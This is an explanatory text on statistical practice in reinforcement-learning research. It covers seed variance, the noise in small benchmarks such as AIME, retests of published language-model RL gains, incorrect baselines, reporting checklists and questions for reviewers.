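Training the largest systems ten or twenty times to get a confidence interval is not feasible. OpenAI, for example, spent about ten months training OpenAI Five, the program that beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in April 2019.

Researchers who use reinforcement learning on language models often have the same problem. The model writes several answers to each question, such as a mathematics problem, and a program gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make the rewarded answers more likely. Verma describes the large published experiments as using a 32-billion-parameter model, dozens of GPUs and two weeks of training. At that speed, comparing two methods with the 16 runs each that Verma calculates for a 5-point gain would take 64 weeks.

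### Training seeds and sampling seeds

A language model gives each possible next word a probability, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. The same model can therefore answer a question correctly once and wrongly the next time. Changing the sampling seed changes these random picks, and is equivalent to running another test episode in a game. Changing the training seed means training the model again. A "mean over ten seeds" in a paper may therefore be an average over ten sets of answers from one trained model or over ten training runs.

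Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show how much a result can depend on the seed. They tuned two versions of a small language model on answers ranked by a panel of AI judges, one using prompts on which the judges disagreed and the other using random prompts. They trained each version with three seeds and tested every model on 120 prompts. The differences between the versions for the three seeds were 0.035, 0.033 and 0.002.

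They count this as three observations, because the 120 prompts are repeated measurements of the same trained models. The mean difference is 0.023, with a 95% interval from −0.023 to 0.069. They also did an exact test. If the choice of prompts made no difference, each of the three differences would be equally likely to be positive or negative, so all eight combinations of signs would be equally likely. Two of them are at least as extreme as the observed result, so p = 0.25. This is the lowest two-sided p-value the test can give with three pairs, and getting below 0.05 takes at least six.

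In *Joint Reward Modeling*, Yang, Long and colleagues (2026) trained an image-editing model by reinforcement learning, with a new reward model to score its edits. They tested each trained model with five sampling seeds and reported headline gains of 1.00 point on one benchmark and 0.50 on another. Because of the cost, they gave no confidence intervals for these scores, but they repeated the training of their own method with three training seeds. The gains were slightly smaller, at 0.95 ± 0.06 and 0.48 ± 0.04 (± standard deviation).

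The paper reports no repeated training runs for the main baseline, a simpler reward model that produced gains of 0.82 on the first benchmark and 0.23 on the second. If the baseline's runs vary as much as those of the new method, the new method's lead is 0.13 ± 0.30 (95% interval) on the first benchmark, which is inconclusive, and 0.25 ± 0.20 on the second, which is probably a real lead. The five sampling seeds don't help with either comparison because they don't measure variation between training runs.

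Variation between training runs can easily be larger than the error that papers usually quote. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), researchers repeated one fine-tuning recipe with new training seeds and always took the model's most probable next word, which removes sampling noise. The variation between runs was roughly twice the usually quoted error. The researchers had implicitly assumed that this variation was zero when comparing recipes.

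*Why2Speak* measures how far a model's actions depend on its written reasoning. The three runs described earlier gave effects between −0.070 and +0.110, and three runs with a second training objective gave +0.080, +0.110 and +0.063. A team that could afford only one run per objective might have found the second ahead by 0.180 or the first ahead by 0.047.

### What a 30-question exam can show

Many papers test language models on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), which has 30 questions a year. One question is worth 3.3 percentage points. For a model that gets half the questions right, the standard error of a single attempt at the exam is

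√(0.5 × 0.5/30) = 0.091, or about 9 points

The 95% range is therefore about 18 points either way. If two models take one attempt each and their errors are independent, one must lead by about 25 points, or eight questions, before chance is an unlikely explanation.

Repeating the exam helps, but only with part of the error. The 9 points combine the luck of the model's answers with the luck of which 30 questions are in the exam. With K attempts, the variance of the average score is

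(variance between attempts)/K + variance from the choice of questions

In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, a small model trained to imitate the reasoning of a much larger one, on the 2024 AIME ten times. Its scores averaged 28.7%, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points. At that average, the formula for a single attempt gives a total error of 8.3 points, so the choice of questions contributes an error of about 6.7 points.

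| Attempts | Error for these 30 questions | Error for similar questions in general |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8 points | 8.3 points |
| 10 | 1.5 points | 6.9 points |
| 64 | 0.6 points | 6.7 points |

Ten attempts are plenty for a claim about the 2024 exam, but a claim about competition mathematics in general needs more questions. When two models take the same exam, part of the error from the choice of questions cancels out in the comparison, because a hard question is usually hard for both.

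Verma found that small tests can give misleading scores. A saved copy of a model that searches for answers scored 66.7% and 41.7% on two sets of about 36 questions each, but 55.6% and 35.0% on sets of 500. Verma now uses 500 questions, which give a 95% range of about ±4.4 points, to choose between saved copies, and treats 36 questions as a rough check that something is happening. Even with 500 questions per dataset, two later evaluations of one model gave averages of 30.8% and 23.1%. Sampling error alone can't explain that gap, and Verma has not found the cause.

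### Retesting published models

Hochlehnert and colleagues wanted to know how many published gains in mathematical reasoning would hold up under a standard test. They first gave nine models three exams with 20 sampling seeds each. They report a standard deviation between seeds of 5 to 15 points, but the maximum on a 30-question exam is 9.1 if the answers are independent. In a caption, they describe the same variation as "up to 15%", which makes more sense as the difference between the best and worst seeds.

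Other details of the test also changed the scores. Running the same model on five computer clusters moved its AIME score by up to 8 points, even after averaging over seeds. Changing the temperature, a setting that controls how often the model picks less likely words, moved scores by up to 15 points. A low limit on answer length reduced scores because it cut models off before they finished. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend using at least ten sampling seeds for small exams and publishing the code, prompts and answers.

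They then retested published models on six exams. The table shows some of these models, which other teams had made by applying reinforcement learning to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B. The intervals are calculated from the published averages and standard deviations using Welch's method, and account only for random variation in the models' answers.

| Model | Score, AIME 2024 | Gain over starting model, 2024 | Gain over starting model, 2025 |
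|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 28.7% | | |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9% | 0.2 ± 5.1 | −1.0 ± 4.5 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7% | 6.0 ± 4.9 | 1.7 ± 5.5 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3% | 7.6 ± 4.3 | 4.7 ± 4.3 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0% | 8.3 ± 5.5 | 8.0 ± 4.5 |

The Open-RS team had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several exams, but the retest found no reliable improvement. Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that only DeepScaleR made robust progress. That seems a little harsh, because the gains of FastCuRL and STILL-3 on the 2024 exam are larger than sampling noise. In one figure, they dismiss the recent improvements for falling within the range of the starting model's scores, but that range describes single attempts, and an average of ten attempts varies much less.

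The 2025 exam gives better grounds for doubt because it was newer, so models were less likely to have seen its questions or been tuned to it. LIMR, a model made by applying reinforcement learning to another starting model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, gained 10 points on the 2024 exam but lost about 1 on the 2025 exam. Still, several methods improved this starting model substantially on larger tests. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, its score rose from 64.3% to between 76% and 80%. The version the Qwen team trained to follow instructions scored 82.9%.

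The retest is good evidence about the models each team released, including evidence that Open-RS1 is no better than the model it started from. But because all of these seeds were sampling seeds, the retest can't show whether a second training run by the Open-RS team would have done better, or whether DeepScaleR was a lucky run.

### When the baseline score is too low

A reported gain also depends on the score before training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu (2025), in *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning for language models. They compared each paper's score for the untrained model with the score in the Qwen team's own publications or in the retest by Hochlehnert and colleagues, who included Prabhu. Most of the papers had baseline scores that were far too low. In several cases, the trained model scored below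 the correct figure for the untrained model.

Their first example is *Spurious Rewards*, a 2025 paper by Shao and colleagues, which reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved greatly on MATH-500 even when the rewards were random. The model's score before training was about 49% in the paper but 64.3% in the retest. The table shows the recalculated gains, assuming the scores after training were right.

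| Reward used in training | Reported gain | Implied final score | Gain over 64.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 28.8 points | 78% | 14 points |
| Wrong answers | 24.6 points | 74% | 9 points |
| Random | 21.4 points | 70% | 6 points |
| Any answer in the right format | 16.4 points | 65% | 1 point |

Chandak and colleagues suspect that much of the training taught the models to cope with how the test is set up and marked. A model can lose marks because it puts the answer in the wrong place, the marking program misreads the answer, or the length limit cuts it off. Better prompts and settings can fix all three problems without training.

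The assumption behind the last column is open to question, as a commenter pointed out when the authors posted the analysis on LessWrong, an online forum. A better test might raise every score by 15 points, both before and after training, and leave the gain unchanged. The commenter also thought 49% was plausible, because the Qwen team had published 55.4%. The authors replied that the 55.4% was for a different set of problems and that two other papers had found about 64% on MATH-500. They agreed that retesting every model under the same conditions would be better, but as far as they knew, none of the papers had released its trained models. The commenter concluded that the papers had given too little evidence, which is a weaker but fairer criticism than saying they were wrong.

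Later experiments support part of the criticism. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the training with random rewards and again found a large rise in Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score. But most of the apparent gain came from adapting to the prompt template, the standard text placed around each question. Without the template, the untrained model already scored about as well. The model's training data also seems to have included the test problems. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, the model could complete 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems when given 60% of the text, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model.

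Researchers still disagree about the effect of random rewards. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) cites experiments by Oertell and colleagues in which random rewards gave no consistent improvement and sometimes did harm. *Checking the Checkers* lists three competing explanations for the reported gains: a side effect of the training algorithm, memorised test questions, and the strength of the starting model. It treats the question as open because the studies used different prompts, algorithm settings and models. In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) link the conflicting results to how well the starting model already suits the task.

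A practical remedy that costs little compared with training is Verma's rule of running the trained model and the starting model through the same script, with the same questions, prompts, length limit and marking program. Even then, the result may hold only for those settings. One of Verma's trained models led its starting model by 16.7 points when the software always took the most probable word, but trailed by 23.6 points when the model could write out its reasoning first. In another experiment, a limit of 512 tokens (words or parts of words) cut off a model's reasoning and made it look broken. With a 2,048-token limit and stricter marking, it scored 90.5% and the starting model 89.5%, a difference well within the margin of error of a 200-question test.

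An identical test removes one source of false gains, but it leaves unequal tuning and the luck of a single training run.

### Estimating the spread from cheaper runs

A researcher with one run of each method can still judge the gap between them if there is some estimate of s, the standard deviation between runs. With one run of each, the smallest gap that would be significant at the 5% level is

1.96 × √2 × s, or about 2.8 × s

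A lead of 3 points is reasonable evidence when the spread is 1 point, but with Verma's spread of 5 points the lead would need to be 14 points.

One way to estimate s is to repeat the experiment with a smaller model. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), a study of models that write code, did three training runs for each of three settings at two model sizes. The standard deviations were 0.7 to 1.0 points with 7 billion parameters and no more than about 0.5 with 32 billion. Using the smaller model's standard deviation for the larger one would have overstated the uncertainty, which is safer than understating it.

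Larger models won't necessarily vary less between runs, and three runs give a poor estimate of the spread. The true standard deviation could be anywhere from half to six times the measured one. Using the spread from shorter runs is riskier. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), models trained with different rewards scored from 7.3 to 73.2 on a programming test after one pass through the training data, mainly because some had learned the answer format sooner than others. By the fifth pass, their scores were similar.

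The same study trained one of its configurations twice. The two copies differed by at most 2.1 points on every benchmark except GPQA, a set of hard science questions, where they differed by 4.0. A 4-point lead on GPQA is therefore weak evidence that one method is better than another. A team with a large budget can at least repeat one configuration, so that readers can see how much results vary between runs.

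Another option is to repeat only the last stage of training. Language models usually go through long pretraining and then supervised training on worked examples before reinforcement learning begins. *MLToolBench* (2026) runs each of two reinforcement-learning methods three times from the same supervised model. The new method succeeded on 68.7 ± 0.6% of tasks and the simpler one on 47.9 ± 1.0%. On less familiar tasks, the lead shrank from 20.8 points to 5.0.

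The paper notes that every run of the new method beat every run of the old one. That alone is weak evidence, because if the methods were equally good, one would still beat the other in every run in one experiment out of ten. The size of the lead relative to the spread between runs is much stronger evidence. But the paper acknowledges that this spread covers only the reinforcement-learning stage. If the supervised model happened to suit the new method, all three runs would share that advantage. The design works well for a claim about what to do with one particular starting model, which is what many users want to know, but a claim about the method in general needs several starting models.

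### One run on many tasks

Researchers who can't repeat a run often test on more tasks instead. Whether this helps depends on whether each task needs its own training run, as each game does in most Atari experiments. If a new method and an old one each have one run on each of 57 games, there are 57 separate pairs of runs. If the new method wins on 40 games, that is good evidence that it helps on these games overall, because chance would produce a result that lopsided well under 1% of the time if the two methods were equally good.

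When a language model takes 20 exams, all 20 scores come from one training run. If that run was lucky, the model may score well on every exam. The extra exams guard against a test that happens to suit the model, but they give little indication of how well a model from another run would score.

When there are a few runs, the order of averaging matters. *Residual Advantage* (2026) averages the three benchmark scores within each training seed, then reports the mean and standard deviation of the three averages. Treating the nine scores as independent results would have exaggerated the evidence. The paper labels the standard deviation as variation between runs, not a standard error or a confidence interval.

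### When one run is enough

One training run is enough to show that something is possible. When OpenAI Five beat the best human team at Dota 2, it showed that a program trained by reinforcement learning could do so, and no second run was needed. One run can also refute a general rule, such as the idea that simulated walking robots need neural networks, which Mania and colleagues refuted with linear policies.

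A single successful run tells readers almost nothing about how often the method works. One success in one attempt is compatible with a success rate as low as 5%. If 30 earlier attempts failed, readers need to know that too. A single failed run is much less informative than a success, because it doesn't show that the method can't work.

One training run would be enough to support a claim that something is possible, such as "Random rewards can improve mathematical reasoning", but the evidence from that run still has to be sound. The doubts about *Spurious Rewards* concern the baseline and the memorised questions, and more training runs would not fix either problem. Supporting the claim requires scoring the starting model and the trained model with the same script, and using an exam written after the starting model's training data was collected.

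Most researchers want to claim more than that a result is possible. If the spread between runs is 5 points and each method is run once, Verma would call a 5-point gain "weak" evidence and a 2-point gain an "anecdote". A team that can afford only one run of each method can publish both scores and the trained models, state that the spread is unknown, and let someone with a larger budget find out which method is better.

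## Writing the report and reviewing it

Readers can judge an experiment only by what its authors write down. This invented results paragraph compares a new algorithm, NewQ, with an older one, BaseQ, and has several common faults:

> We evaluate NewQ with three random seeds. After careful tuning, it reaches **512 ± 33** points on the benchmark, compared with the 370 reported for BaseQ in the original paper. This 38% improvement sets a new state of the art.

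Suppose the three runs scored 512, 471 and 398 points. The number in bold, 512, is the best of the three, and their mean is 460. The 33 is the standard error of that mean, so it doesn't belong next to 512. The 95% confidence interval for the mean is 460 ± 143, or 317 to 604, which includes BaseQ's 370.

### Rewriting the paragraph

The authors now repeat the experiment properly, with the 24 runs per method planned earlier. The right-hand column, read from top to bottom, is their new paragraph.

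| Weak version | Rewritten version |
|---|---|
| "We evaluate NewQ with three random seeds." | "We trained each method 24 times, a number we fixed after a ten-run pilot. We excluded no runs." |
| "After careful tuning" | "We tried 25 settings of each method, with three runs per setting, and kept the setting with the highest mean. The 24 final runs used new seeds." |
| "on the benchmark" | "Each run lasted 10 million steps. Its score is the average of 100 test games played by the final network, under the current rules." |
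| "it reaches **512 ± 33** points" | "NewQ averaged 431 points (95% t-interval over runs 400 to 462, standard deviation 74, range 291 to 566)." |
| "compared with the 370 reported for BaseQ in the original paper" | "BaseQ's original code averaged 378 (350 to 406, standard deviation 66, range 254 to 497). In ten runs under the older rules it averaged 381, close to the published 370." |
| "This 38% improvement sets a new state of the art." | "NewQ led by 53 points, or 14% (95% Welch interval 12 to 94 points). We tested no other methods." |
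| (nothing) | "We have published our code and the scores of all 221 runs, including pilot, tuning and preliminary runs. They took about 440 GPU-hours." |

The lead has fallen from 142 points to 53. Using the mean instead of the best run accounts for 52 of the 89 lost points, the new runs of NewQ for 29, and rerunning BaseQ for 8. The authors had decided in advance that a lead under 74 points would be too small to matter. The interval includes 74, so they should add that NewQ is probably better but may not be better by enough to be useful.

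Someone who plans to train NewQ only once needs to know how much single runs vary. Patterson and colleagues suggest a tolerance interval, a range that contains a given share of all possible runs with a given confidence. The range from the lowest to the highest of 24 runs contains at least 90% of possible runs with only about 71% confidence. For 95% confidence, 46 runs would be needed.

### What the published standards require

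Joelle Pineau of McGill University developed *The Machine Learning Reproducibility Checklist* (2020), a one-page list for authors. For experiments, its items include the exact number of training and evaluation runs, the range of settings tried, the method of choosing among them, and an average with a measure of variation. It sets no minimum number of runs.

NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference formerly called NIPS, introduced its own checklist in 2021, with some of the wording taken from the reproducibility checklist (NeurIPS, 2021). Authors must now answer each question with "Yes", "No" or "N/A" and a short justification, and the conference rejects papers that leave the checklist out (NeurIPS, 2026).

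The question on statistics covers error bars, confidence intervals and significance tests, at least for the main claims. Authors should explain what variation the error bars represent, how they calculated them, what they assumed, and whether the bars show standard deviations or standard errors. If they haven't checked that the errors are normally distributed, NeurIPS would rather they call a bar "2-sigma" than a 96% confidence interval. That avoids a false label, but the bar is still easy to misread, because even with normally distributed scores, two standard errors either side of the mean give about 82% confidence with three runs and 88% with five.

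The Reinforcement Learning Conference (RLC) gives stricter advice in its instructions to reviewers (RLC, 2025). One example it gives of a major error is claiming that a method is significantly better based only on learning curves averaged over five seeds, with overlapping shaded regions. It also warns that three runs are often too few for statistical claims, and that authors need to justify using standard errors or interquartile means. RLC considers claims to the state of the art rarely informative and rarely true.

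Patterson and colleagues are stricter still about the number of runs. They say that five runs are too few for strong claims in almost all cases, and that even 30 may not be enough if the scores are heavily skewed. In one of their examples, DQN on a small navigation task called PuddleWorld, about 5% of runs fail badly. Ten runs will miss these failures entirely about 60% of the time, which makes the average too high and the spread too small. They found that about 30 runs were enough to estimate the average accurately, but that many would still miss every failure about 21% of the time.

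| | *The Machine Learning Reproducibility Checklist* | NeurIPS | RLC | Patterson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of runs | State it exactly | No minimum | Three often too few | Five almost always too few for strong claims |
| Uncertainty | Any measure of variation | Standard errors allowed if labelled | Standard errors need a justification | Confidence or tolerance intervals, not standard errors |
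| Tuning | Give the range and the selection method | Explain how the settings were chosen | Tuning only the new method is an error | Same number of settings for every method |
| Code | Lists what shared code should include | Encouraged but optional | Not covered | Enough detail to reimplement the algorithm |
| Runs too expensive | Not covered | Valid reason to omit error bars | One run can support the right claim | Do a cheaper experiment |

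The biggest disagreement is about cost. NeurIPS accepts computing expense as a reason for leaving out error bars. Patterson and colleagues argue that a laboratory that can afford only one rat has to do different research, and that so do reinforcement-learning researchers who can't afford enough runs. That rule would exclude work on the largest systems if it applied to every paper. But they also distinguish scientific studies of algorithms from demonstrations of what a system can do, and a demonstration may need only one run.

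A reasonable compromise is to excuse missing runs because of their cost, but not to accept claims that depend on those runs. Reviewers can already apply this rule at NeurIPS, because the first question on its checklist is whether the claims match the results. The review form of ICML (2025), another large machine-learning conference, also has a question about whether "clear and convincing evidence" supports the claims.

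### How closely authors follow the standards

Authors fill in checklists themselves, so counting their answers can't show how many papers comply; someone has to read the papers. Henderson and colleagues did this for seven papers in 2017, but that sample is too small and too old to describe current practice.

Papers from 2026 vary widely in how many training runs they use. *Residual Advantage* and *MLToolBench* used three per method, *Endpoint Replay* used ten per game, and *When (and How) to Trust the Expert* used 50 or 100 per task. These papers aren't a random sample, so they don't show what is typical.

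*Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, a blog post about model evaluations, criticizes AI companies for often publishing plots without error bars and says the bars they do publish are nearly always standard errors. This is one writer's impression and isn't based on a count.

*PowerZooJax* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) says that many benchmarks for controlling power grids lack standard protocols and evaluation records, which makes results hard to check independently. Repeating the experiments isn't always practical either, since training and testing the baselines for one of these benchmarks took about 120,000 CPU-hours.

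Patterson and colleagues give an example of what a paper can leave out. They tried to reproduce the comparison of SAC with DDPG on HalfCheetah from the 2018 paper that introduced SAC, using 30 runs per method instead of the original five. When they followed the paper's description, SAC's average was lower than the published one.

They then looked at the code and found that several of its examples began training with a period of random actions, which the paper didn't mention. When they added 10,000 steps of random actions, SAC's average closely matched the published curve.

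Their runs still varied more than the original ones. They got an even closer match by keeping only the best five of the 30 runs, which they did only as a test and call bad practice. This doesn't show that the SAC team selected its runs, because the shaded regions in both studies extended from the lowest score to the highest. If scores are normally distributed, the range of five unselected runs is on average only 57% as wide as the range of 30.

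The baseline was a more serious problem, because DDPG scored much higher with better settings than it did in the SAC paper. When neither algorithm had the random start, DDPG was competitive with SAC and probably better. Readers could not have learned this from the SAC paper's error bars.

Reviewers don't always apply the standards either. The organisers of the first RLC, in 2024, reported that many of the initial technical reviews were poor, although they had given reviewers detailed instructions. Some of the worst came from people who had won reviewing awards at major conferences. The organisers read every review and asked for improvements or found new reviewers, but they doubt they could do this for a larger conference.

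### Why careful authors are at a disadvantage

The rewritten paragraph about NewQ is more useful than the original, but "a 14% lead over one baseline" is less impressive than "a new state of the art". In *Throwback Thursday*, the machine-learning researcher Colin Raffel argues that reviewers with too many papers fall back on crude tests, such as whether a method achieves the best score. This is his opinion and not a measurement, but even a weak incentive to claim the best score can have an effect.

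Suppose a team tests ideas that add nothing to the invented algorithm from the earlier sections, which averages 370 points with a standard deviation of 70. If the team does three runs of each idea, reports the best one and copies 370 as the baseline, it will find a gain of at least 20% for about 38% of these useless ideas. A team that compares the means of 24 runs per method will find a gain that large for about one useless idea in 8,000.

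The careless team can also test 16 ideas with the 48 runs that the careful team needs for one comparison, and can expect six apparent gains of 20% or more. If reviewers reward large gains and don't check how the team got them, the careless team will publish more.

Conferences have tried to change what reviewers reward. RLC tells them not to criticise a paper because its method isn't the state of the art, unless the authors made that their goal. NeurIPS (2026) tells reviewers that new insights from evaluating existing methods are as valuable as a new method. It also has a category for negative results, but the result must be surprising, and the authors must analyse it instead of just reporting that an experiment failed. A careful finding that NewQ has no reliable advantage would probably not qualify.

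A 2025 position paper, *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track*, proposes a separate conference track for papers that find errors in published work. This would give researchers more reason to do checks like the SAC study. The proposal relies partly on anecdotes and personal experience, because there is little peer-reviewed evidence about such critiques.

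### Whether checklists improve the evidence

Benjamin Recht, a co-author of the 2018 study of simple random search, thinks the NeurIPS checklist encourages form without substance. *Standard Error of What Now* (Recht, 2025) describes how a single question about error bars in 2021 had become a long paragraph of rules by 2024. Recht considers the original question reasonable, especially for reinforcement learning, where results can vary wildly, but sees no evidence that the added detail improves papers. Recht also points out that many of the field's most important ideas came from intuition.

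Recht is right that authors can follow the detailed rules without having good evidence. Suppose the NewQ authors replace 512 with the mean of 460 and add a footnote: "± shows one standard error over three training seeds, calculated with the usual formula and assuming normally distributed scores." They can now truthfully answer "Yes" to the NeurIPS question about error bars, but they still have only three runs, a copied baseline and an interval from 317 to 604.

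The footnote does help, though, because it gives the number of runs and the type of error bar. A reader needs both to calculate the interval from "512 ± 33" and see that the claim is weak.

The argument about intuition is less convincing. Intuition may be the best source of new ideas, but researchers still need to find out which ones work. The ideas that Recht mentions, such as attention mechanisms, became standard after many people had tried them. Most new algorithms never get that much testing, so the first paper on an algorithm may be the only evidence of whether it works.

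Recht also objects that NeurIPS has detailed rules for error bars but doesn't require authors to release their code. In its guidelines, NeurIPS accepts "no because the code is proprietary" as an answer. Recht attributes this to the influence of private companies on the conference. Putting error bars ahead of code is odd, because Patterson and colleagues found the random start in SAC's code, and no rule about error bars would have revealed it.

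One possible remedy is preregistration. Researchers publish their plan before the experiment, which makes it harder to choose the tasks, the measure or the number of runs after seeing the results. Patterson and colleagues similarly advise stating the hypothesis and design in advance. But a reinforcement-learning team can run an experiment privately and then register it as a plan, so readers have to trust that the plan came first. Recht (2025), in *Metascience of Pull Requests*, agrees with a colleague who values preregistration but wouldn't make it compulsory. Recht would require only openness about code, data and models.

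Publishing every run's score takes less work than preregistration and is easier to check. The file for NewQ would need only 221 rows, each with the method, settings, seed, purpose of the run and score. Readers could then calculate whichever average or interval they prefer. For the weak version, a three-row file would have shown that 512 was the best score, not the mean.

Authors can still leave runs out of the file, but a reviewer may be able to tell from the compute they report. NeurIPS asks for the compute used by each run and by the whole project, including failed experiments. If each run takes two GPU-hours and the project took 440, there should be about 220 runs. If the file lists only 48, the reviewer should ask about the rest.

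### Eight questions for a reviewer

The first question determines how much evidence the paper needs. If the authors claim only that something is possible, asking for 20 runs is unreasonable. When the evidence is too weak for the claim, narrowing the claim is often the easiest solution, and RLC lets the senior researchers who handle papers request this. If the authors won't narrow the claim and need new runs to support it, RLC considers rejection the likely outcome.

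1. What do the authors claim? Compare the abstract with the main results table. There is a problem if the abstract has "outperforms" or "state of the art" and the table has one run, one rival or a lead with no interval.

2. How many times did they train each method? Be suspicious of "ten seeds" if the paper doesn't say whether they are training seeds. They may be ten tests of one trained policy.

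3. Which runs and checkpoints does the score include? Look for words such as "best", "top" and "peak", and for plots with fewer curves than the stated number of runs. A diverged run that the authors replaced also counts as selection.

4. What do the error bars show? A "±" without a definition is the obvious sign. Patterson and colleagues suggest another: a shaded region narrower than the ups and downs of the average curve itself.

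5. Where did the baseline's score come from, and were the rules the same? A score that matches an older paper to the last digit is probably a copy. Check the length of training and the limit on episode length too. On the Mountain Car task, Patterson and colleagues found that a 200-step limit made an algorithm look better and more consistent than a limit of 10,000 steps.

6. Did every method get the same amount of tuning? The usual warning is "default settings" for a baseline on a task it wasn't designed for. In one of Patterson and colleagues' examples, a new algorithm appeared to be much better than DQN on a simulated moon landing until they retuned DQN.

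7. Is there an interval for the difference between the methods? Many tables just put the highest mean in bold, even when the lead is much smaller than the error bars.

8. Could someone else recalculate the result? If the authors haven't published the individual scores, ask for them. They already have the file, so cost is not a good reason to refuse.
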